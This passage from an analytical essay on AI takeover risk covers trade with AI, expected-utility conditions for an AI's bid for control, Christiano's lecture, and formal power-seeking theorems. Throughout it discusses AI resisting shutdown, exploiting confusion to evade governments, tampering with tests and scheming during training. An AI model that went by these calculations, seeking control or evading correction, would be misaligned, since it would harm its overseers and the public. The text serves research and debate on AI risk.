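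Trade doesn't remove the danger, however. An AI that expects people to shut it down still scores 1 by attacking and 0 by waiting, and people face the same choice. With trade, both sides would keep the peace once they trusted it, but somebody has to create that trust. Repeated dealing can help, for reasons discussed later in connection with ruthless bargaining.

The rights also need a court that can enforce them. The state can make a firm pay an AI's unpaid wages, but it may be unable to enforce a judgment against an AI that has become stronger than the state. Property would also give an ambitious AI money to spend on gaining power, perhaps so gradually that it never had to seize power outright. The proposal therefore looks best while AI systems have something to lose that people can still take away.

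### What trade does not promise

Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from exchange, but not that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. In the inspection example, suppose the AI costs £5 an hour to run and does 100 inspections in that time. Each inspection then costs 5p, so nobody would pay a person more than 5p for one. A person who does two an hour would earn at most 10p an hour. She would be better off selling those inspections than not, but she still couldn't afford enough food to survive.

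An economist could reply that the AI's time may be worth far more than its electricity. Suppose computing power is so scarce that the AI could earn £5,000 an hour by designing medicines. If it can do 100 inspections an hour, each one costs it £50 in lost earnings. A person who does two an hour could then charge nearly £50 for each and earn almost £100 an hour. This is right, and it makes people's wages depend on how scarce computing power remains. But machines also need land and electricity, and if they bid up the price of a field, people have to pay more for food grown on it. Owners kept far fewer horses once they had lorries, even though horses retained some comparative advantage.

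Critics of the trade argument often say that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with us, just as we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, replies in *We don't trade with ants* (2023) that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. Ants could clean inside machines, find leaks, weed gardens and carry small objects through gaps too narrow for a hand, all in return for crumbs, but we can't explain the job to them or agree on terms. People and AI systems can talk to each other, so the comparison leaves out the ability that would make trade possible.

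Grace's essay rebuts a bad argument against trade, but being able to talk isn't enough to protect the weaker party. European settlers in North America could talk to the people who already lived there, and for generations bought furs from them and made treaties with them. The settlers still took their land when they were strong enough to do so. The theory of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, and doesn't cover a party that can take what it wants.

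Yudkowsky pressed this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He was answering people who hoped that a superintelligence would have the whole solar system to exploit and would leave the Earth alone, since that would cost it almost nothing. The share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is

$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{r^2}{4d^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

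where *r* is the Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the Sun. An AI that wanted to collect all of the Sun's energy would give up less than half a billionth of it by letting the Earth keep its daylight.

Yudkowsky compared this with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury goods magnate, for $77, which was about the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault still wouldn't send it. Having a lot of something isn't a reason to give any of it away. An agent that wants as much energy as possible also wants the last half-billionth, unless it has some reason to leave it.

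Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault applies only to an AI that is wholly indifferent to people, has a goal it can never fully satisfy, and is strong enough to take what it wants at no risk. Arnault won't give you $77, but he doesn't burgle your house to take $77 from you either. He wouldn't notice the gain, and he is restrained by law, habit and some regard for other people. Even a weak regard for people would be enough for an AI to give up half a billionth of the sunlight.

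### When a bid for control would pay

Risk is where trade recovers much of its appeal. Suppose an AI can have a sure 10% of the world's resources by dealing with people. Alternatively it can bid for control, which would bring it everything with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. If *u* is the value it places on a given share of resources, and having nothing is worth 0, then the bid has the higher expected utility when

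$$p\,u(1) > u(0.1)$$

The answer depends on how quickly further gains lose value to the AI as it gets more. In the table, control of everything always has a value of 1.

| How the AI values resources | Value of a sure 10% | When the bid pays |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 0.10 | *p* above 0.10 |
| As the square root of the amount | about 0.32 | *p* above about 0.32 |
| 10% satisfies its goal completely | 1 | never |

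An AI with an unlimited appetite would thus take the gamble even with a nearly 90% chance of losing. One that valued each extra share less than the last would want about a one-in-three chance of winning. An AI that needed only a tenth of the world would never take the gamble, because it could gain nothing by winning.

These figures assume that the winner gets all of the world's resources. If the fighting would destroy 40% of them, the first AI in the table would need a *p* above about 0.17. If it also had to split the rest equally with four allies, its own share would be 12%, and it would need a *p* above about 0.83. Rivals therefore restrain an AI partly by reducing what it would gain from winning control, as well as by making control harder to win.

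Carlsmith has since laid out more fully when a takeover would be rational for an AI. It must be able to plan, and to carry its plans through. It must care about results far enough ahead for a takeover to succeed and be of use, and it must actually consider taking over. After that, he thinks the choice depends on how much it likes its best peaceful option (*B*), how much it would value having taken over (*A*), how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way (*I*), and how it would regard a failed attempt (*F*). Put together with the chance of success, a takeover is rational when

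$$p\,(A - I) + (1-p)\,F > B$$

This case is the first row of the table, with *A* at 1, *B* at 0.1 and the other two at zero. If failure meant deletion, which the AI valued at −0.5, it would try only if *p* were above 0.4. If failure counted as zero but the AI disliked lying and killing enough to set *I* at 0.9, it would never try.

Carlsmith's main observation is that the classic argument skips most of this calculation by assuming that the AI could take over very easily and in many ways. If *p* is close to 1, the consequences of failure hardly matter. If there are many routes to power, the AI can probably find one that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. If that assumption is weakened a little, the AI's other motives matter a great deal. An AI that wants a single paperclip, and is already 99.9% sure of having one, would be foolish to attempt a takeover with a 1% chance of getting the paperclip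 destroyed. In his mathematical work, Tarsney likewise finds that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

People can therefore make a bid for power less attractive by offering the AI better terms, punishing failure, training in inhibitions and keeping its chance of success, *p*, low. But each measure has limits. Better terms are less persuasive to an AI whose goal has no upper bound. An AI that expects its makers to delete it anyway loses nothing by failing. And offers and penalties that deterred one model may not deter a successor with a much higher *p*.

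### Christiano's second lecture and the sceptics

Christiano devoted his second Hinton Lecture, on 10 November 2026, to why that probability might soon be high. According to the transcript from Christiano and Wiblin, by a takeover he means that AI systems would make the decisions on Earth, as people do now, and that the US president would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen facing the US military. He would not call serious damage alone a takeover.

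BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports the board member's view that, if progress since 2018 is a guide, the world in four years could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything, think far faster and pursue their goals relentlessly. He listed hacking, persuasion, new weapons and the use of robots among their advantages. He also thinks a country or company would be at a disadvantage if it did without AI while its rivals used it. That makes it hard to keep the systems out of positions where they could do the most harm.

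Christiano said in the lecture that an AI trying to escape control could recruit human allies or play people who want different things against each other, so it wouldn't face humanity as a single opponent. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes his example of a government that takes drastic steps to shut an AI down. An onlooker might not know whether the AI was at fault, or whether the government or a technology company was abusing it. Officials would need public support just when, in his words, "it's going to be very unclear what is happening."

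This answers part of the argument from rivals. Competition among people gives an AI customers and protectors, and a government that suspects a foreign enemy may hesitate to switch off its own best system. But this only describes what could happen. Human conspiracies also exploit confusion, and many collapse because an ally reveals the plan or demands too much. An AI would also have to manage allies it couldn't fully control.

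In October, the cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman argued that people could "easily, trivially defeat a country of Einsteins in a data center". He was speaking in a debate that Liron Shapira hosted and published as *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. When Shapira raised the number to a billion minds running ten times faster than ours, Korman did not change his answer. He expects security failures to do real harm without ending the world, which would give people chances to learn and fight back.

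Shapira objected that he couldn't see anyone with the power to shut down all the AI companies. Korman answered that somebody at another firm might raise the alarm, and that as a last resort the president could send drones to destroy the data centre. Those powers are real, and a young AI system depends on buildings that people can find. But Korman's reply works only if officials know which buildings to hit and are willing to hit them, and in Christiano's scenario they can't agree on either.

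Both men's predictions also depend on how much time people would have between a frightening failure and an irreversible one. Over decades, companies could repair their security and courts could work out rules for dealing with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, list a May 2026 essay against skipping "the hard work of AI governance", but hardly any of that work would get done within a few months.

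Christiano expects the time to be short because AI may soon speed up its own development. Infobae reports that he cited a test from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. A year earlier, AI systems had done fewer than 2% of them acceptably, and he put the current figure at around 40%. In two months he had raised the probability he gave to a sustained acceleration being possible from one half to about two thirds, though he admitted that the data deserved little confidence.

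Such an acceleration is the exception Narayanan allows for, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether a superintelligence could arrive before institutions had adapted, and less about what it could do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had already warned that middle ground is hard to find between their view and the fast forecast in *AI 2027*. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. Christiano told his audience that three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data and reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish the results.

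## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

Several researchers have tried to replace the stories about coffee robots and timber buyers with proofs. Most of the proofs build on a simple count. Suppose an agent can either let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room that offers three. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is best in one case in four, and in the other three the agent does better by entering the room. The agent doesn't have to fear death or want power for this to hold, because the room offers more of the outcomes it might want.

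### From a count to a theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into the best-known theorem on the subject in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, a standard way to model an agent that acts in steps. At each step, the world is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent picks an action. The state and the action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can.

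The discount rate, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the highest possible total discounted reward.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

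$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here *R* is a randomly drawn reward function, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*\* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would collect from *s* onwards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that reward. The fraction in front turns the total over future steps into an average per step.

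In the example, suppose each outcome lasts forever and its reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets a reward of 1/2 on average. An agent at the door of the room can pick the best of three outcomes, which gives an average of 3/4. Shutdown therefore has a power of 1/2 and the doorway a power of 3/4.

The theorem concerns "most" reward functions, a term Turner and colleagues use in a special sense. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for any set of values, at least as many ways of assigning those values to the outcomes support the claim as oppose it. For example, the values 10, 5, 3 and 0 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and something in the room gets it in the other 18.

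"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves two main results, both of which hold for most reward functions in this sense. First, a state with more options than another has at least as much power. A state has more options if its possible futures include a copy of the other state's futures under different labels. The room has more options than shutdown because staying for ever with one of the room's outcomes has the same shape as staying shut down for ever. Second, an agent following an optimal policy does at least as well by taking the action that keeps more options open, provided it can't reach those options some other way.

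Another result directly concerns shutdown. For most reward functions, an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward will avoid ending up in any one state it can never leave. In the video game Pac-Man, walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. Dodging the ghost is therefore better under most reward functions, including the many unrelated to the game's usual score. The result depends on the agent caring about later rewards, because an agent that cared only about the next step would gain nothing from options further away.

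The action that leads to more power isn't always the better choice. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a small environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time. This can happen because power is an average, which a few high values can raise. For example, an option worth 10 in a third of cases and nothing otherwise has a higher average than an option always worth 3, but it is the better choice only in that third of cases.

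Turner and colleagues say their results suggest that agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". But they only conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking agents would disempower anyone else.

### Agents that are not optimal

No trained system acts optimally in a complex environment, so a theorem about optimal policies might not apply to real machines. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the optimality assumption and requires only that the agent be "retargetable", meaning that someone can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another by changing a setting, such as its reward function.

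Suppose Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and values these at 10, 5 and 0. He then walks into a ghost and dies. If we swap the values of death and the cherry, he goes for the cherry, and if we swap death and the apple, he goes for the apple. Each setting of these values that leads him to die has two partners that keep him alive. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if every setting that leads to one kind of outcome has *n* such partners, and no two settings share a partner, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the other kind. This puts a number on "most", which in the earlier theorem could mean an even split.

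The agent need not be clever or have preferences. One that picks an ending at random qualifies, though one that always walks into the ghost doesn't. But training methods seem to become more retargetable as they improve. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of traps in which rewards are rare. An early learning program called DQN never got out of the first room, so no choice of reward could have sent it to another room. A program that can explore the whole level can learn to fetch a sword from a distant room if it is rewarded for doing so. Companies want methods they can apply to any task, so they have good reason to build retargetable ones.

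Turner and Tadepalli concluded that the agents of 2022 were safe in this respect only because they couldn't carry out the long series of actions needed to resist their designers. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so that limitation is less reassuring now.

They also warned against reading too much into the result. In a footnote, they cited Turner's argument that a reward function need not describe a trained network's goals. Reward adjusts the network during training, and so affects how it behaves later, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward in new situations. The theorems count reward functions, whereas the worry is about goals. If the two can differ, a result about most reward functions doesn't carry over to most trained systems.

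Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to narrow this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assumed that an agent learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training, and that it then meets a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. The training rewards don't determine how the agent values outcomes it never reached, so the counting argument applies again to those outcomes. Under some simplifying assumptions, the agent will probably avoid shutdown. This result is closer to what people want to know, but it treats the learned goal as a random pick from all the goals that fit the training. Real networks may be much more likely to learn some of those goals than others.

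### When other people own the resources

None of these models includes people whose resources the agent could take. An older model, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015, does, at least in outline. Thorstad examines it at length in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). In their model, the universe has several regions, and people live in one of them. At each step, the agent moves resources between regions and acts in each one to maximize total value across them all.

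Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent indifferent to a region will strip it of resources whenever doing so yields at least as much as it consumes and the agent can use the proceeds elsewhere, unless another way of exploiting the region yields even more. If the agent does care about the region, but never by more than some amount *c*, it will still strip the region once the gain elsewhere exceeds *c*.

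They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent values 1s, gives each region a weight, and can scramble a 1 in one region to get the energy to turn a 0 into a 1 in another. Suppose people's region has 1,000 1s and a weight of 0.2, while an empty region has plenty of 0s and a weight of 1. Each bit the agent moves loses 0.2 and gains 1, so it moves all 1,000 for a net gain of 800. If people's region had a weight of 2, the agent would move resources the other way.

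Thorstad finds the result for indifferent agents plausible but hardly new, and gives the example that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. What matters is how much weight the agent gives to people's region, and somebody has to choose that weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason why designers would make it low. They do argue that even an agent that valued people's region highly would fill it with what the agent likes, and that people's tastes are too complicated to match by luck. This may well be true, but Thorstad points out that it doesn't follow from the theorems.

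The theorem doesn't apply, even to a wholly indifferent agent, if people can make the agent lose more than it gains by stripping their region of resources. This condition matters for the earlier dispute about trade.

### Counting sheep

Thorstad earlier separated the claim that power is useful from the claim that agents would seek it to a catastrophic degree. In his view, the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't show that an agent would want control, or anything close to it. At best they show that an agent would resist being shut down, which even an agent that wants to save the whales has reason to do. That resistance matters for whether people could stop an agent that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't explain why the agent would try.

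One could argue that keeping options open requires taking resources from people, who might close those options. Thorstad answers that removing people could also close options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. And an agent can value its options, as people do, without causing a catastrophe to protect those options.

His cleverest objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep. It can move freely among these states but can never leave the network. In the earlier example, if Dreamland has five outcomes and the room still has three, an agent with random values goes to Dreamland in five cases out of eight. Engineers could make this as likely as they wished by adding outcomes to Dreamland.

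If the theorem predicts real behaviour, the danger has an absurdly easy fix. A defender will naturally reply that no intelligent agent would be fooled by it, because one kind of sheep-counting is much like another. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but points out that if the agent gives all five dreams the same value, they count as a single draw, and the chance that Dreamland is best falls from 5/8 to 1/4. The physical environment is the same in both cases, so the result depends on which outcomes the agent treats as different, which is a fact about its goals.

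Counting outcomes therefore can't replace knowledge of what the agent cares about, whether the count is used to argue for power-seeking or against it. The timber-buying agent cares only about the firm's margin, and it can't buy timber while it is in Dreamland or switched off. It would avoid both, however many sheep the engineers added. The earlier argument that it would resist shutdown still holds because it didn't rely on counting outcomes.

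Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's values reveals much about real agents. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most arrangements of his values make him some kind of criminal. But his upbringing was never likely to produce most of those arrangements, so he isn't honest by luck. In the same way, an agent with decent training might reliably prefer being shut down to harming people, however many harmful outcomes are possible.

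A little arithmetic shows how easily training could overwhelm the count. With four outcomes, equal chances give shutdown one case in four. Suppose instead that training is 1,000 times as likely to make the agent rank shutdown first as to make it rank any particular one of the other three first. The chance that it accepts shutdown is then

$$\frac{1000}{1000 + 3} \approx 99.7\%$$

If training favoured one of the other outcomes just as strongly, the chance would be about 0.1%. The number of outcomes hardly affects the chance in either case.

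Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some arrangements likelier than others. But they added that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad's comparison with his own upbringing doesn't settle whether it is. Parents have had a very long time to learn how to raise people who don't rob old ladies, while engineers are new to training capable AIs and can't easily inspect the result.

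### What random desires would favour

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Gallow tests the idea differently, by assuming that an agent's desires are random and working out what follows. His agent is an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. He assumes that no possible world is likelier than any other to please her, that her liking for a world is as likely to be above the average as below it by any given amount, and that knowing how she feels about one world reveals nothing about how she feels about the rest. Sia can also care about how an outcome came about, so calculating digits of pi without a break can be better or worse for her than calculating them after a war.

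In a one-off choice between any two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, differences appear, and Gallow finds that she leans towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose her liking for each world follows the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ. The value she puts on an action then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots + p_n^2}$$

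where the *p*s are the probabilities of the worlds it might bring about. An action with one certain result has a spread of σ, while a coin toss between two worlds has a spread of about 0.71σ. Averaging two random values pulls the result towards the middle, so a gamble is less often the best option on the list, and also less often the worst.

Gallow finds that Sia also leans towards keeping her desires. Suppose that if she keeps them, she can later choose between A and B, but if she changes them, she will certainly choose B. Keeping them lets her pick the better of two results, while changing them leads to only one. If the values of these three results are independent and drawn from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best in two cases out of three.

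Lastly, Sia leans towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose somebody offers her a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. She will probably decline the first prize, because there is a nine-in-ten chance that the best one comes later. This is close to the result of Turner and colleagues and arises for much the same reason.

Gallow does not find a general tendency to favour survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. Becoming more intelligent might even leave more to chance, since Sia, his hypothetical agent with random desires, can't know what a more intelligent version of herself would decide. Preferring more choices also doesn't mean preferring to stay alive. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Most of the plans open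 to her begin with pulling the trigger, so an agent with random desires will probably pull it.

A critic who commented on Gallow's draft thought it left out the main point, that an agent can first put itself in a better position and then pursue its goals. The critic imagined an agent that has a million steps in which to make small changes to the world and could spend one of them on a technology that makes every later change ten times as large. Even if Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, nearly all the best plans might start with the technology. Similarly, if nine out of ten plans share a first step and every plan is equally likely to be the best, that first step is the right one 90% of the time.

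Gallow replied that he didn't know what would happen in this case. More plans may begin by seeking power, which favours seeking it, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against it. That is a fair answer about random desires, but the critic's example shows why the idea of convergence seems so natural, since most things that people want an agent to do in the world go better with better tools.

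### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney thinks the claim that power is a convergent goal contains some truth, and he tries to determine how much. He treats each option as giving an agent access to a set of lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its values are drawn at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of preferences, and ensures the agent cares about something.

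He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A goal is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option that serves the goal as to choose the alternative. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose that option, and absolutely convergent if the agent is practically certain to.

The strength of the convergence depends on how "a wider range" is defined. If one option offers every lottery the other does and some more, power is strictly convergent, because the agent loses nothing by taking the wider option and may gain. If the wider option extends the other in every direction, so that the agent can make whatever it wants a little more likely, power is absolutely convergent. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power come close to absolute convergence, though only with a good deal of idealisation.

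Convergence weakens when two options have matching probabilities but assign them to different outcomes. Suppose a fixed lottery gives the agent a 1/2 chance of tea, 1/3 of coffee and 1/6 of cocoa. The alternative lets it choose between a lottery with the chances of tea and coffee reversed and another that favours coffee even more. An agent with randomly drawn preferences is no more likely to pick the alternative, even though it offers more choice, because agents that prefer tea to coffee take the fixed lottery and only those that prefer coffee take the alternative.

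Tarsney's results lend some support to survival as a convergent goal, while Gallow's don't. They differ because of how each describes outcomes. Tarsney supposes that a living agent could get whatever would happen after its death by doing nothing, so survival never takes an option away. Gallow lets Sia care about the difference between being dead and being alive and idle, so dying can lead to an outcome that surviving can't. Gallow's description allows for stranger agents, but Tarsney's probably fits most goals that a company would try to give a machine, since an AI that buys timber, for example, has no reason to prefer being deleted to doing nothing.

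In real choices, one option rarely offers everything the other does and more, because taking one path usually closes others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what a random agent will do. In the table below, the agent faces four outcomes. It can either rule out any one of them and get a 1/3 chance of each of the other three, or raise the chance of any one of them to 1/2 and get a 1/6 chance of each of the rest.

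| Agent | Value of ruling one out | Value of making one likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that objects to only one outcome wants the power to prevent it, while an agent that is satisfied by only one outcome wants the power to bring it about. Neither kind of power is greater in general, so nobody can predict what an agent will choose without knowing something about how agents get their values.

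The prediction becomes stronger if an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. With such power, both agents in the table would get the full 1. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, but whether an agent would risk trying for it still depends on its chance of success and on what it could get without trying. Tarsney therefore thinks we may learn rather little from convergence about agents in a crowded world much like ours, where nobody can hope for total control and trying to seize power is risky.

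Even absolute power in his sense need not reduce anyone else's power. He imagines a group ordering a pizza, whose members will each agree to any topping that another suggests. Each of them can bring about any pizza, so each has absolute power over the order. One person's power reduces another's only when they want different toppings and won't give way. An AI agent whose goals conflicted with ours would be in that position, but the conflict would come from the goals, not from the mathematics of power.

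### What would turn a theorem into a forecast

Thorstad sees Gallow's work as further support for his view that the argument needs substantial assumptions about an agent's motives. To predict what a trained system would do, a theorem would need something like

$$P(\text{seeks control}) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid \text{training})\;P(\text{seeks control} \mid g,\ \text{situation})$$

where *g* runs over the goals the system might have. The existing theorems mostly deal with the second probability, and they do so in simple worlds. Real situations also include rivals and the risk of failure, which can make a bid for control a poor choice. The theorem would also have to cover systems that plan imperfectly, or that dislike seizing power as such. Tarsney suspects that allowing for such a dislike wouldn't change much if we were wholly ignorant of an agent's values, since a liking for power would then be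 just as probable. But developers aren't wholly ignorant, and they can train for the dislike.

The probability of each goal given the training is harder to estimate. Turner and colleagues weighted every arrangement of rewards equally, Gallow and Tarsney drew desires at random, and Krakovna and Kramar kept the goals that fit the training and treated the choice among them as open. Each assumption is a reasonable way to model ignorance, but none is based on measurements of what training does. If training usually produces goals that leave people in charge, it will very rarely produce goals that make power-seeking likely. If it often produces a goal such as getting a high score by any means, power-seeking could be likely in the systems that companies build. Gallow concludes that finding out will take careful empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to want, if they want anything at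 all.

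## Whether training gives AI systems goals of the dangerous kind

The convergence argument depends on a system having a goal that concerns the outside world, lasts over time, is hard to satisfy and gives people little weight. A modern AI system with such a goal would probably have acquired it in training, so it makes sense to start with what training rewards.

### What each kind of training rewards

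The first stage is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. If the model gave the actual next word a probability of *p*, its penalty is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model slightly to reduce the penalty.

Nothing that happens in the world after a prediction affects this penalty, so pretraining doesn't reward the model for bringing anything about. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) stresses that developers have to train a language model further before it acts as an optimiser. But the training text is full of people pursuing goals, and a model that predicts it well has learned how both honest merchants and swindlers talk and can continue a text in either voice.

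Next comes training on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts which one they will prefer:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If one answer scores a point higher than another, people will prefer it about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. This rewards honesty and consideration where people can recognise them, and the appearance of them elsewhere. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* describes an agent that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover its arm between the ball and the camera, which fooled the people judging it.

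The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) explain in *Artificial Intelligence* that the designer doesn't specify how to do the task. The system tries it and receives a reward, and the training program modifies the system to do better. Suppose a model attempts a programming job ten times and passes the tests three times. Training makes the steps it took in those three attempts more likely. If the model tampered with the tests to pass in one of those attempts, training makes tampering more likely too. This stage rewards results and persistence. It gives people's interests only as much weight as the scoring does, which for a programming test is usually none.

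### Wrong rewards and wrong lessons

Training can go wrong when designers reward something other than what they want, a problem called reward misspecification. In the video game CoastRunners, researchers wanted an agent to win a boat race, but they rewarded it for points scored by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race.

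Even with the right reward, a system may learn a different goal that produces the same behaviour in training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), always put the coin at the right-hand end during training. When they moved the coin after training, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent still played well, but it had learned to run to the right instead of to reach the coin.

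More varied training can help with this. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins wherever they were. But varied training doesn't always work. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a maze game in which agents were supposed to find cheese but learned to head for the top right corner, and some of this behavior persisted even when the trainers sometimes put the cheese elsewhere. Variety also doesn't correct a wrong reward, so the boat would have learned to look for a lagoon on every course even if it had trained on a hundred of them.

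### Reach, duration and appetite

Current training readily produces goals about the outside world, because customers want agents that get things done there. Bales and colleagues note that developers might deliberately design systems to pursue goals, or that this behavior might emerge when they train a system to do complex tasks well.

Training does much less to directly encourage long-term goals. Reinforcement learning divides the work into episodes and usually counts only the reward earned within each one. An agent that gave up reward in one episode to be stronger in a later one would score worse, so training would discourage this. A longer-term goal would have to arise as a by-product, much as running right did in CoinRun. For example, an agent rewarded for fixing faults might come to want the software to keep working after the episode ends. Episodes are also getting longer as companies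 train agents for longer jobs.

How hard a goal is to satisfy depends on how it is scored. An agent can satisfy a pass-or-fail test, but it can always try for more profit, which has no upper limit. Even after passing a test, an agent may keep going, as Yudkowsky's hypothetical cauldron-filling robot does, unless the scoring also penalizes time and side effects.

The hardest question to judge is whether training produces systems that give people little weight. Training on human judgements pushes systems towards consideration for people, while training on tasks often pushes them to get results regardless of how they affect people. Most of the evidence below is about which of these influences prevails.

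### Instructions in plain language

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language models have made the problem much easier. They describe agents that store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences, which a language model uses to choose the agent's actions. The designer of a boat-racing agent can write "Try to win the race" instead of devising a formula for good racing, and the model can distinguish winning from circling in a lagoon. If two possible goals always coincided in training, she can say which one she means. She can also read the agent's plan before it acts.

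Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use Carlsmith's premises to estimate how much difference this could make. Assuming that people build the systems in question, Carlsmith's figures imply about a 10% chance of catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the probabilities of alignment difficulty and disempowerment by ten and halve the probability of power-seeking, which lowers the chance to about 0.05%. With more modest reductions, they get 1.9%. They offer these figures as illustrations.

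Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument is persuasive about misunderstandings, and today's agents usually understand what people mean. But it dates from 2023 and assumes that the language model has no stake in how the agent acts. They thought the model would have no reason to mislead anyone, partly because nobody would tell it that its answers were controlling an agent. Companies have since used reinforcement learning to train models on agents' tasks. A model may now be told to repair a program honestly after thousands of training episodes that rewarded it for passing the tests by any means. An agent's written goal may therefore differ from what its training favours. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini partly foresaw this, warning that developers would have an incentive to invest in agents trained by reinforcement learning if those agents performed better.

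### Counting the goals a system might have

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope offer a separate reason for optimism in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They criticize an argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI system that behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. According to this argument, a schemer could score well with almost any long-term goal, while a sincere system needs a fairly specific one, so there are more possible schemers than sincere systems.

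Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. A network that has only memorised its examples can give any answer to new ones, so there are far more possible memorisers than networks that have learned the pattern. Yet a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible sums with four-digit numbers learned to do others. Researchers have also searched for networks that do badly on new examples, and found some that were nearly perfect on their training examples but got less than 53% of new ones right, when guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training instead reached 98.5% on new examples.

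So training doesn't pick at random, and a count that ignores its preferences says little. *Counting arguments in AI safety* builds this condition into the argument, which applies only in the absence of a good reason to expect the rarer outcome. Critics replied in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that one can count goals after weighting them by simplicity, since training seems to favour simple patterns. Suppose there are 1,000 wrong goals, each of which takes *k* more yes-or-no choices to specify than the intended one, and each extra choice halves the chance that training finds it. The chance of getting the intended goal is

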